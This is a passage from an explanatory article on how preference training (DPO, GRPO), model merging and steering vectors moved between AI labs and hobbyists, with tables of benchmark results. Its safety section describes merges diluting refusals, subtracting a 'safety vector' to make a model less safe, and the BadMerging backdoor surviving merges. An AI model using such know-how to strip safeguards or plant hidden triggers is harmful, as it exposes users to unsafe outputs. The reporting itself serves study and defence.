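However, parts of these variants did reach larger projects. Ai2's Tülu 3 averaged log-probabilities over tokens, as SimPO does, but kept the comparison with the starting model. Two of the 2026 models described below do the same, and their reports cite both projects. Nvidia's Nemotron 3, from December 2025, combines DPO with binary classifier optimization, which, like KTO, can learn from single answers marked good or bad. Because a lab can adopt only one part of a method, counting the models trained with SimPO would understate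 its influence.

### Delta learning

UltraFeedback was designed on the assumption that preference data should include very good answers. Tülu 3, released in November 2024, took this further by drawing answers from 22 strong models and using GPT-4o as the judge. In 2025 Scott Geng and colleagues tested whether the answers had to be good.

They started with an 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and scored 76.0% on a test of school mathematics problems. They then collected answers from two smaller Llama 3 models. One had 3 billion weights and scored 75.7%, about the same as the student. The other had 1 billion weights and scored 44.4%. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, give the results:

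| Further training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the 3-billion-weight model's answers | 70.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the 1-billion-weight model's answers | 46.4% |
| DPO, preferring the 3-billion-weight model's answers to the 1-billion-weight model's | 81.5% |

Fine-tuning the student on either small model's answers made it worse, but training it to prefer one model's answers to the other's made it better, even though neither model was better than the student. The proposed explanation, called the delta learning hypothesis, is that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than how good the better one is. This fits how DPO works. Each training step pushes the student towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, so features that both answers share, including mistakes, tend to cancel out, whereas supervised fine-tuning copies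 the mistakes too.

The 2025 paper then replaced Tülu 3's 22 models with two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion weights, and dropped the judge, assuming instead that the larger model's answer was better. It reports that this recipe matched Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks. People with little money could therefore make preference data on a home computer without paying a lab for answers or agreeing to its terms.

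Ai2 applied the finding in Olmo 3, released in late 2025, but used stronger models for the preferred answers. The chosen answers came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. Ai2 also included weak models among those whose answers the judge compared, and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

The results were messier in a real project than in the simple experiment. The model sometimes said its name was ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. It did better on tests of hallucination but seemed to hallucinate more in use, which Geng and Lambert blame on a bias towards certain answer lengths. They also found that the better of two supervised models could end up much worse after DPO, which is awkward if separate teams handle supervised training and DPO.

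Hugging Face's SmolLM 3, released a few months before Olmo 3, took its chosen and rejected answers from the same two Qwen models. A match this specific would normally suggest that one team copied the other, but Lambert says they made the choice independently and at about the same time. His account is believable because anyone who wanted a wide gap in quality within one family of open models would have considered Qwen 3, and these were the largest and smallest of its standard (dense) models.

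### DPO in 2026

By 2026 developers typically used DPO as one step among several, often alongside reinforcement learning. Mistral, the Paris company that made Zephyr's base model, trained its small *Ministral 3* (2026) models with online DPO. In this method, the model being trained writes two answers to each prompt, and a reward model estimates which one people would prefer. The training then weights each answer by its estimated chance of winning, instead of treating one as the certain winner. An answer that gets stuck in an endless loop automatically loses. Mistral found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than supervised fine-tuning or DPO on a fixed dataset. For its reasoning models, it used online DPO as the final step after reinforcement learning and hid the model's written reasoning from the reward model.

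Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, has a fully public recipe. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) took prompts from Olmo 3's preference data and replaced the original answers with new ones from 24 models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters. A large Qwen model scored the new answers. They then paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst, which they describe as consistent with delta learning.

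Xu and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model on this fixed dataset before online DPO, because online DPO alone had made its answers short and brittle. The 8-billion-parameter model needed only online DPO. Average scores on their development benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one. Broken outputs from the larger model fell from 10.6% to 3.3%.

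β was 25 in the offline stage and 0.1 in the online stage, a difference that matters to anyone copying these settings. The offline stage averages its log-ratios over tokens instead of summing them, so they are much smaller. For a 250-token answer, a β of 25 on the average has the same effect as a β of 0.1 on the sum.

The news and information company Thomson Reuters used DPO to adapt Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion weights, for legal and tax work (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Thomson*). The team ran two stages of DPO before reinforcement learning. They chose DPO because it cost less than reinforcement learning and because plain supervised fine-tuning quickly damaged the model's general abilities. They still added a supervised term to the loss, making it stronger for tasks with a single correct format and weak or absent for matters of style. This term also keeps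 the chosen answer from becoming less likely, which can happen under ordinary DPO.

After the first stage, the model's scores were 9.1% higher than before on multilingual tests and 5.1% higher on reasoning, but 2.9% lower on coding and 3.3% lower on writing. The second stage taught it to carry out long research tasks. The team took recorded attempts at these tasks, cut them off at important decisions, such as whether to search for a source or answer from memory, and had several models continue from the same point. The team then compared the continuations to create preference pairs about that one decision.

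Chen and colleagues also found that the best dataset mixture for a small model would have done worse on the large one than a mixture chosen by hand. The learning rate and β, however, had transferred from Zephyr to Tülu 2 without trouble. A hobbyist who develops a recipe on a small model may therefore find its settings easier to pass on than its data mixture.

### DPO or reinforcement learning

People have argued since 2023 about whether DPO is as good as PPO, the method it replaced. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did at least as well as PPO in controlling the sentiment of film reviews, summarising posts and holding short dialogues. But their models had at most 6 billion weights, and these tasks are narrower than a general assistant's. Zephyr, which was trained with DPO, also beat Xwin-LM, a model of the same size trained with PPO, by 7.34 to 6.19 on MT-Bench. The two had different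 base models and data, so their scores are weak evidence about the algorithms.

The main argument for reinforcement learning is that it keeps scoring new answers as the model writes them. Ordinary DPO learns from answers collected earlier, often from other models. As training changes the model, it starts to write answers unlike any in the dataset, and DPO has no data on whether those are good. The reward model in reinforcement learning can also score answers that no person has compared, although it may score them inaccurately.

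Comparisons that hold the data fixed tend to favour reinforcement learning, but not by much. Lambert cites several and describes DPO as "a hair behind". In one of them, Hamish Ivison and colleagues (2024) found PPO ahead by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Meta's experience with Llama 3 favoured DPO, perhaps because Meta repeated DPO with new answers each round.

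Online DPO keeps DPO's loss but trains on new answers generated by the model during training, and Mistral found it clearly better than the offline version. This suggests that a good part of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the new answers rather than the algorithm. Neither Mistral nor the Apertus team reports a direct comparison with PPO, so the rest of the gap is uncertain.

Online DPO also loses much of DPO's appeal to hobbyists, because it needs a judge and a lot of computing power to generate answers. The online run for the larger Apertus model used 144 nodes of a supercomputer, 16 of them just for judging. Someone at home can usually run only the offline version. Lambert judged in 2026 that DPO leads to a solid model "but not to the best model", and that most labs have the engineers to do something better.

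### GRPO moves from DeepSeek to home computers

Reasoning models shifted attention back to reinforcement learning, because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem without data on human preferences. Hobbyists took up group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek, a frontier lab, introduced in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning and later used to train R1.

PPO normally trains an additional network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO replaces this network with a simple comparison. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer's training signal is

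(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a signal of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the correct solutions more likely. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

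TRL added GRPO in January 2025, the same month DeepSeek released R1. In February, Unsloth combined GRPO with adapters and said users could train a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 7 GB of GPU memory. The Thinking Machines experiments later that year supported this use of adapters. TRL and Unsloth both used the name GRPO and credited DeepSeek, so the transfer from lab to hobbyists is as clear as the one from Stanford to Hugging Face.

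GRPO takes a lot of compute as well as memory, because the model has to write all those answers. In one set of experiments, the Apertus team ran GRPO for 200 steps with 64 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem, or 102,400 answers per run. Hobbyists therefore tend to use small models and short tasks. They also need a model that already solves some of the problems, since it learns nothing from a group of eight failures.

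Most hobbyists took no interest in GRPO until almost a year after its publication. R1 gave them a reason to try it, much as Zephyr had done for DPO.

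## Model merging

Model merging combines the weights of several finished models by arithmetic. Unlike GRPO, it needs no training or data, and it can run on a laptop without a graphics card. In March 2024, merges made up a third of the top 100 models on the best-known ranking of open models. Frontier labs merge models too, but most seem to have got the idea from academic papers, some of which their own employees helped write.

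### Why averaging can work

The simplest merge takes n models of the same shape and averages them weight by weight:

W = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ) / n

Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a network that works poorly. For example, both networks might have one unit for verbs and one for numbers, but in opposite order. They would do the same job, but averaging them position by position would give two identical units, each half for verbs and half for numbers.

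Models fine-tuned from one base largely avoid this problem, because they inherit their units in the same order and then move only a little. At Alibaba, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that supervised fine-tuning usually changed each weight by less than 0.002. Researchers picture all possible settings of the weights as a landscape whose height is the loss, or how badly the model does its task. Fine-tuned copies of one base tend to end up in the same valley, so the point halfway between them is usually low too. A survey by two Tencent researchers, Song and Zheng (2026), *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, gives a limit on how bad that midpoint can be:

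loss at midpoint − average loss of the two models ≤ (L/8) × (distance between them)²

L measures how sharply the loss landscape can curve. Halving the distance between two models cuts the worst-case harm from merging them to a quarter, though there is no guarantee that merging will improve performance.

Averaging models' weights can improve performance because it moves the weights towards the middle of a flat region where loss is low, Andrew Gordon Wilson told Nathan Lambert and Jacob Morrison for an Interconnects post in early 2024. Wilson, who co-wrote an influential 2018 paper on averaging weights, explained that small changes do little harm in such regions, that models there tend to cope better with new data, and that bigger models have bigger flat regions.

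Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, tested weight averaging on CLIP, an image model. They fine-tuned it 72 times with different settings to recognise the objects in ImageNet photographs. Normally, they would have kept the best model and discarded the other 71. The best single model got 80.38% right, and a model made by averaging the weights of all 72 got 79.97%. A "greedy soup" got 81.03%. To make one, the researchers start with the best model and add the others in order of accuracy, keeping each one only if the averaged model does no worse on held-out images. On five sets of unusual or harder pictures, the plain average of all 72 scored 51.45% and the best single model 47.83%.

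### Task arithmetic and sign conflicts

The models in that soup had all learned the same task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combined models that had learned different ones. They subtracted the base model W₀ from each fine-tuned model and called the difference a task vector. The merged model is the base plus a scaled sum of these differences:

W = W₀ + λ × [(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₀) + … + (Wₙ − W₀)]

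With λ = 1/n, this is the plain average. A larger λ keeps more of what each model learned, and subtracting a task vector instead of adding it removes a behavior. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Fine-tuning on polite comments instead reduced toxic outputs to only 1.8%.

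Trouble starts when two models have moved the same weight in opposite directions. Here are three weights from an imaginary chat model and an imaginary coding model with the same base:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chat model's change | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.06 |
| Coding model's change | +0.04 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Plain average | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.105 |
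| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The third weight mattered to both models, but their changes nearly cancel out, so averaging and task arithmetic leave it almost where the base had it. TIES, from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, deals with this in three steps:

1. Trim: keep only each model's largest changes, usually the top 20%, and set the rest to zero. In the example each model keeps two of three, so the chat model loses its +0.01 and the coding model its +0.04.
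2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining changes and see whether the total is positive or negative. For the third weight, +0.06 beats −0.05.
3. Merge: average only the changes that have the winning sign, and ignore zeros.

TIES discards the coding model's change to the third weight, in the hope that one intact change will help more than two that cancel out. When Yadav and colleagues merged versions of the language model T5-large trained for different tasks, plain averaging scored 59.6, task arithmetic 73.3 and TIES 76.9. Merging takes less compute than training one model on all the tasks together, but that model scored 88.1, and the separate models averaged 88.8 on their own tasks.

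### DARE, SLERP and stacked layers

DARE ("drop and rescale"), the method in the Alibaba paper, sets a random share p of a model's weight changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p at 0.9, a tenth of the changes remain and each becomes ten times as large, so their expected total stays the same. Each layer output sums thousands of products, so the random errors mostly cancel. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little effect on performance. If two models each keep a random tenth, only about 1% of the weights have changes from both, which leaves far fewer conflicts. DARE fails on models that have gone through long further pre-training, whose changes reach about 0.03.

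SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) comes from a 1985 paper on animating rotations in computer graphics. It blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line:

W = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] × W₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] × W₂

Here Ω is the angle between the two lists of weights, and t is how far to go from the first to the second. If two lists of length 1 are at right angles, their plain average has length 0.71, while SLERP's midpoint has length 1. For models whose weights have barely changed from a common base, the angle is tiny and the two methods give nearly the same result.

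Stacking takes some layers from one model and some from another, or repeats layers of the same model, and places them on top of each other to make a deeper network. This can work because each layer makes a fairly small adjustment to a running set of activations, so a layer can often work with input from a layer it wasn't trained with. Goliath 120B, which hobbyists admired for its writing, combines layers from two 70-billion-weight Llama 2 models. Each of those has 80 layers, and Goliath has about 137. Unlike an averaged model, a stacked one takes more memory and runs more slowly than its parents.

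### From image models to MergeKit

Researchers at the University of Washington, Columbia, Tel Aviv, Google and Meta wrote the 2022 soup paper, and a team at Washington, Microsoft and Ai2 wrote the task arithmetic paper the same year. Hobbyists were already merging image models by then. Stability AI released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and Morrison and Lambert found a merging example on GitHub from that September. The most obvious use was anime. Someone who liked one model's faces and another's colours could try blending the two.

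Around the time of the task arithmetic paper, a popular interface for Stable Diffusion gained an "add difference" mode, which does the same calculation by subtracting one model from another and adding the result to a third. The two appear to have originated independently, since nothing connects the mode to the paper and subtracting the base is an obvious thing to try for anyone who wants only what a fine-tuned model has learned.

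A Reddit user quoted in the Interconnects post explained why there were so many image merges: "People do model merges because it's easy." Training was hard, so few people did it. The user also thought 90% of the merges had become impossible to tell apart.

The programmer Charles Goddard was central to the growth of language model merging. In the summer of 2023, Meta held back the 34-billion-weight version of Llama 2, so Goddard made a 22-billion-weight substitute, "Frankenllama", by adding parts of an older, larger LLaMA to the 13-billion-weight version. It wasn't very good without further training. His program MergeKit was much more useful. The user writes a short text file that names the models, the method and the settings, and other people can copy and change this file. MergeKit loads only the pieces it needs at each moment, so it can merge models much larger than the computer's memory.

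Popular merges combined models from many groups. MythoMax, a favourite for role-play, blends Nous Research's Hermes with Chronos, Airoboros and Huginn. Toppy includes Zephyr, which was trained with DPO.

In early 2024 Goddard joined Arcee, a small company in Florida that builds specialised models, and MergeKit moved to Arcee's GitHub account. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) credits the main methods to research papers, with averaging from Wortsman, task arithmetic from Ilharco, TIES from Yadav, and DARE from Yu at Alibaba. For SLERP, it cites the 1985 paper and links to LLM-SLERP-Merge, a GitHub repository by a user called Digitous, so the code for applying SLERP to language models came at least partly from a hobbyist.

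### What the leaderboard measured

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models by their average score on six public tests. According to Goddard and colleagues, merges held 20% of the top 50 places and 34% of the top 100 on 15 March 2024, which means they held almost half the places from 51 to 100. The best models with 3 and 7 billion weights were both merges. A DARE merge by Yu and colleagues had also taken first place among 7-billion-weight models.

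These rankings are weak evidence that merging makes better models, because the test questions and answers were public and some were in training data, a problem called contamination. For example, TruthfulQA, one of the six tests, overlaps with the training dataset UltraFeedback. A model trained on contaminated data can score well by reproducing memorized answers, and a model merged from it can do the same.

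The way people made merges then spread contamination from leaked test answers. They merged high-scoring models, submitted the results, and used the winners as parents for the next round. Each round favoured whatever raised the score, including leaked answers, so contamination could spread without anyone cheating or even knowing about the leak. If it added 12 points on one test, the six-test average rose by 2, which could move a model up many places in a crowded leaderboard. Luck also inflated scores, because when someone makes 50 merges and posts the one with the best test score, that score usually overstates the model's ability.

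Hugging Face replaced all six tests in June 2024. It said some newer models showed signs of contamination, particularly on TruthfulQA and the mathematics test GSM8K, whose questions had ended up in instruction datasets. Nobody has worked out how much of the merges' success came from contamination.

The MergeKit paper also has a small experiment of its own. Goddard's team merged Llama 2 7B Chat with Meditron, a version of Llama 2 7B with a lot of further pre-training on medical text:

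| Model | US medical licensing exam | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 35.90 | 46.37 |
| Meditron | 38.40 | 33.06 |
| Straight-line blend | 39.10 | 48.44 |
| SLERP | 39.20 | 47.97 |
| TIES | 38.73 | 45.03 |
| DARE with TIES | 36.37 | 41.17 |

The two simple blends scored slightly higher than both parents on both tests. The paper says that all the merges outperformed Meditron on medical tests, but its own figures show that DARE with TIES did not. We would expect that result given Yu and colleagues' warning about further pre-training.

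### Merging models from strangers

Hobbyists usually merge whatever they find on Hugging Face, while research papers have mostly merged models trained neatly for separate tasks. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested something closer to the hobbyist case. They took four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and found 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. These included a smart-home assistant, an Italian model, a theorem prover and a model for judging offers on the television show *Shark Tank*. The researchers merged random groups of them with MergeKit and ran 16 standard tests. The table gives the average change from the original model, in percentage points:

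| Method | 2 models | 4 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | +1.07 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.22 | +0.36 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −5.36 |

Task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, was the only one to give reliable gains, and those were about one point. Merges of two models beat the original only about half the time, while merges of six or more always did. Only a quarter of single fine-tuned models beat the model they came from, although a model tuned as a smart-home assistant can still do that job well after getting worse at science questions.

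Hitit and colleagues explain that task arithmetic effectively averages the changes from fine-tuning, so the merged model stays close to the original model. TSV-Merge and Iso-C rearrange the main directions of change. This helped with image models, but in this study it moved the weights several times as far and damaged the merged models. Almost nothing went wrong when the researchers merged only mathematics and medical models, so conflicting goals seem to be the main problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 13% of the two-model merges beat the best single fine-tuned model, and no merge of four or more did.

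The study didn't test SLERP or DARE, and its models were small. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) merged versions of Google's PaLM models with up to 64 billion weights and found that the different methods gave very similar results at the larger sizes. Both studies suggest that much of the added complexity in newer methods is unnecessary, which fits with labs mostly using plain weighted averages.

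### Merging at the labs

According to its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta averaged checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from the end of pre-training. At each stage of post-training, it also averaged models trained on different data or with different settings. The report cites the soup paper and Wilson's 2018 paper, among others, for this second use. Ari Morcos, who co-wrote the soup paper, was at Meta when it came out, so Meta didn't need a forum to learn about averaging.

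Google is a similar case and had three authors on the soup paper. The Gemma 2 report says that Google averaged models from runs with different settings, and cites WARP, a method by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Ramé had published on weight averaging before working there. Gemma 3 used an improved version of WARP. WARP uses SLERP to combine models after reinforcement learning. Hobbyists had made SLERP popular and had been applying it to language models for months by then, so DeepMind could have picked it up from them, but it could equally have taken it from the graphics literature.

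Cohere, a Canadian company, used merging to divide up the work on Command A in 2025. Separate teams trained expert models for areas such as code, safety and long documents, and Cohere combined them by weighted averaging before a final round of training. This avoids finding a single data mixture that suits every area. Hitit and colleagues note that the merged model kept much of the experts' ability in their own areas but didn't surpass them. Cohere's researchers had already compared merging with mixing data in a 2024 paper, so this use of merging also seems to have come from the company's own research rather than from hobbyist forums.

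Ai2 could have learned about merging from research papers or from hobbyists. For the larger Olmo 3 model, it ran a late stage of pre-training twice with different random seeds and averaged the resulting weights, much as in a model soup. Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Ali Farhadi of Ai2 had co-written the task arithmetic paper. Lambert and Morrison, who also worked on Olmo 3, had spent part of January 2024 reading about anime merges and MergeKit, so they knew what hobbyists were doing. But averaging two runs of one's own model owes more to the papers.

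The evidence for hobbyist influence is better at two smaller companies. Upstage, a South Korean company, released SOLAR in December 2023. To build it, Upstage took two copies of the 32-layer Mistral 7B, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and stacked the rest to get a model with 48 layers and 10.7 billion weights. Upstage then continued pre-training to repair the join. Hobbyists had posted stacked Mistral models of about the same size that autumn, usually without the further pre-training. Upstage's paper presents the method as the company's own and cites earlier work on enlarging image networks. Upstage also merged some of its fine-tuned models, and the paper mentions that the company wrote its own code for this although MergeKit existed, so Upstage knew of the hobbyists' main tool. It is uncertain whether Upstage also got the idea of stacking from hobbyists,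 because cutting the same number of layers from each copy is the obvious choice.

Sakana AI, in Tokyo, openly built on hobbyist practice. In a March 2024 paper, it described merging as dependent on human intuition and replaced that intuition with an evolutionary search, which tries many recipes, keeps the ones that score well, varies them and repeats. Sakana merged a Japanese chat model with two English mathematics models, all based on Mistral 7B. The merged model solved 52% of a set of Japanese mathematics problems, compared with 30% for the best of the three original models. Arcee added evolutionary search to MergeKit soon afterwards, so this method went from hobbyists to a company and back within a few months.

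Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters used merging in 2026 to stop a model from forgetting. They trained Qwen3.5 on up to 200 billion tokens of legal, news and general text, which weakened skills that Alibaba had given it in post-training. They first tried gentler training, with LoRA adapters, smaller steps or fewer tokens. This reduced the forgetting, but the model learned correspondingly less law. What worked was to train hard and then blend the result with the model from before:

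W = α × W(after) + (1 − α) × W(before)

The team tried four learning rates, four amounts of text and blends that gave the new model a weight (α) of 10% to 100%. Aggressive training with a small α beat gentle training on both legal and general tests. Merging, along with later DPO and reinforcement learning, also restored enough of the model's ability with long texts that the team dropped a planned long-text training stage. The report credits earlier research on adapting finished models. Morcos, who co-wrote the soup paper, went on to co-found DatologyAI, which helped write this part of the report.

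The large labs and the hobbyists most likely learned merging from the same papers, but they merge for different reasons. A lab averages its own runs, which share a base, a purpose and most of their data, and in theory this is the safest case. A hobbyist combining a chat model from one stranger with a story-writing model from another has a harder problem, and TIES, DARE and SLERP were attractive because they appeared to offer a solution.

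### What happens to safety training

Safety training is also a change to the weights, so a merge can dilute it. Suppose someone averages two models made from the same raw base, one trained to refuse dangerous requests and one trained only on mathematics. The merged model gets half of the change that produced the refusals. That may or may not be enough to make it refuse, because refusal tends to switch on or off rather than weaken gradually. If both models instead come from a chat model that already refuses, the merge keeps that model's safety training except for what the fine-tuning removed. Many merges in 2023 and 2024 were of the riskier first kind, since they combined fine-tuned versions of the raw Mistral 7B.

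*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) found that common merging methods pass on a parent model's unsafe behaviour along with its skills. Using examples of refusals to help choose the merging weights gave better results, because safety then became another skill to preserve. In a 2024 comparison, Cohere found that merging a safety-trained model with a general one could give safety scores up to 10% better than training on the mixed data.

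Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024) used task arithmetic to restore safety that models had lost through ordinary fine-tuning. They computed a "safety vector" from the difference between a safe model and a deliberately unsafe version of it, then added this vector to the fine-tuned models. Harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in models trained with adapters and from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned ones, with little loss of skill. Subtracting the vector works just as well, so anyone who has it can also use it to make a model less safe.

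A parent model can be malicious too. BadMerging, a 2024 attack, hid a backdoor (a secret trigger for bad behaviour) in one image model, and the backdoor survived merging with several clean models. Someone who merges strangers' models would have trouble noticing the backdoor, because the merged model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

Ordinary benchmarks don't show whether a merge has weakened a model's refusals. In the study by Hitit and colleagues, the 12 versions of each base model included at least one with its refusals removed, but none of the 16 tests measured refusals. A merge could therefore score higher on those tests while answering requests that the original model would have declined. Hobbyists who choose merges by leaderboard score have the same problem, and it gets worse when they combine models that are already merges. MergeKit saves a recipe with each model it makes,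 but the recipe lists only the immediate parents, so tracing a model back several generations requires every earlier uploader to have kept their recipe.

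## Steering vectors

Unlike merging, which permanently changes a model's weights, steering changes only the model's activations as it writes, so the user can turn the effect up, down or off. Independent researchers, nonprofits and academics worked out the usual method in 2023, and by mid-2024 free software let people use it on a home computer. Hobbyists still seem to have used it much less than fine-tuning, while Anthropic made it a regular part of testing its own models.

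### A direction for cheerfulness

When a model reads text, each layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, adds to them and passes the result on. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and uses 1,600 numbers per token, so each list is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space. Researchers have found that shifting this point in a particular direction often strengthens one trait or topic in the model's writing, whatever the text is about.

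To find a direction for cheerfulness, a user runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in that respect, such as "Act extremely happy" and "Act extremely sad". A program records the activations at one layer and subtracts the averages:

v = average activation for happy prompts − average activation for sad prompts

Whatever the prompts have in common, such as their grammar, cancels out. The result, v, is the steering vector, which hobbyists usually call a control vector. When the model later answers an ordinary question, the program adds v at the same layer:

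new activation = old activation + c × v

The number c sets the strength, and a negative c pushes the model towards sadness. Suppose that a model had only three numbers per token, and that the averages were (0.9, 0.2, −0.4) for happy prompts and (0.1, 0.4, 0.0) for sad ones. Then v is (0.8, −0.2, −0.4), and it changes an activation of (0.3, 0.5, 0.6) as follows:

| Strength c | Activation after steering |
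|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.7, 0.4, 0.4) |
| −0.5 | (−0.1, 0.6, 0.8) |
| 10 | (8.3, −1.5, −3.4) |

At a strength of 10, the vector overwhelms the original activation, which held the information the model had computed about the text so far. The later layers then receive numbers unlike any in their training, and the output tends to become incoherent.

The programmer Theia Vogel (vgel), in *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, made an honesty vector and asked Mistral 7B what to tell the boss after a late party. The answers show how the strength matters:

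| Strength | Mistral's answer |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | It had stayed out late at "a social gathering" |
| −1.5 | The party was a work event |
| −2 | The sky was green, and a pencil was a secret weapon |
| 2 | It would explain honestly and apologise |
| 3 | "a global pandemic that has caused a global pandemic", over and over |

Adding the vector also made Mistral judge a stranger to be honest when Vogel asked about the stranger's intentions, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The vector therefore seems to represent honesty as a subject as well as the model's own truthfulness.

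### From a forum post to llama.cpp

Researchers had been doing this kind of arithmetic for years. By 2016 they could add a smile to a generated face by moving along a direction inside an image model. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues steered language models with vectors, but they had to find each vector by gradient descent, the method also used to train models.

Alexander Turner and colleagues replaced this search with subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another. They posted the method on an AI safety forum in May 2023 and published a paper that August. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart et al., 2023) calls the method activation addition. It needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". With the resulting vector added to its activations, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful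 and I want to be with you forever". Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of the model's texts containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

The effect on toxicity was smaller. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of Meta's OPT model fell from 0.134 to 0.112, and its writing became less fluent. Llama 3's fell from 0.114 to 0.108. The group also spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2 speak French but didn't find one.

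Turner and one co-author were independent researchers, and others worked at a nonprofit or a university. The paper lists Monte MacDiarmid under Anthropic. But its current version includes tests on Llama 3, which came out in 2024, so we can't tell from that listing where MacDiarmid worked when the group had the idea. Turner and colleagues also note that Li and colleagues had independently developed a similar method for making models more truthful.

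*Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., October 2023) presented a wider set of techniques for reading a model's activations as well as changing them. Its authors included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. According to Turner's paper, this work followed Turner's, which establishes the order but not whether one group borrowed from the other.

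The origin of the next refinement is clearer, because Turner co-wrote the paper that introduced it, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs of prompts, which reduces the influence of any one pair's wording. They also added the vector at every token after the user's prompt, whereas activation addition had changed only a few positions at the start.

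Vogel brought the method to hobbyists in January 2024 with *repeng*, a free software library (Vogel, 2024). Users need about ten lines of code to generate the pairs and about a minute to compute a vector for each layer. In the README, Vogel says that some of the code comes from Zou's repository and asks academic users to cite Zou's paper. This transfer through shared code took about three months.

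The news spread quickly. In February, Willison called the vectors "surprisingly easy to both create and apply". According to *Episode #258* of the podcast Practical AI, a host found Vogel's post after a guest from a distributed research group had mentioned "activation hacking". In *miqu-control-vectors*, a hobbyist called trollkotze posted ready-made vectors for Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, with patches for running them in llama.cpp.

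llama.cpp gained its own support for control vectors in 2024. In June it added a program for making them, according to the file history of *cvector-generator*. One of the program's examples uses a 4-bit copy of Llama 3 and no graphics card, so people could now make vectors on the same modest computers they used for chatting.

### Golden Gate Claude

For Anthropic's best-known demonstration of steering, in May 2024, researchers found the direction with a sparse autoencoder instead of contrasting prompts. The autoencoder is a second network, which they trained to rebuild Claude 3 Sonnet's activations by adding together a few directions from a list of millions. They then looked at which texts and pictures activated each direction, or "feature", and found one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

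For 24 hours, the public could talk to a version of Claude with this feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that, when asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The company stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor fine-tuned it.

Vogel had suggested in January that features might produce cleaner control vectors than prompts do. The suggestion referred to an earlier Anthropic paper on features, so the company was already working on the idea, and Golden Gate Claude did not result from Vogel's suggestion.

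In October, Anthropic tested whether the method had more practical uses. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes turning 29 features related to social bias and politics up and down. Scores on a knowledge test held up at steering strengths between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside them. Within that range, a feature for "neutrality and impartiality" lowered bias scores in all nine categories of a standard test.

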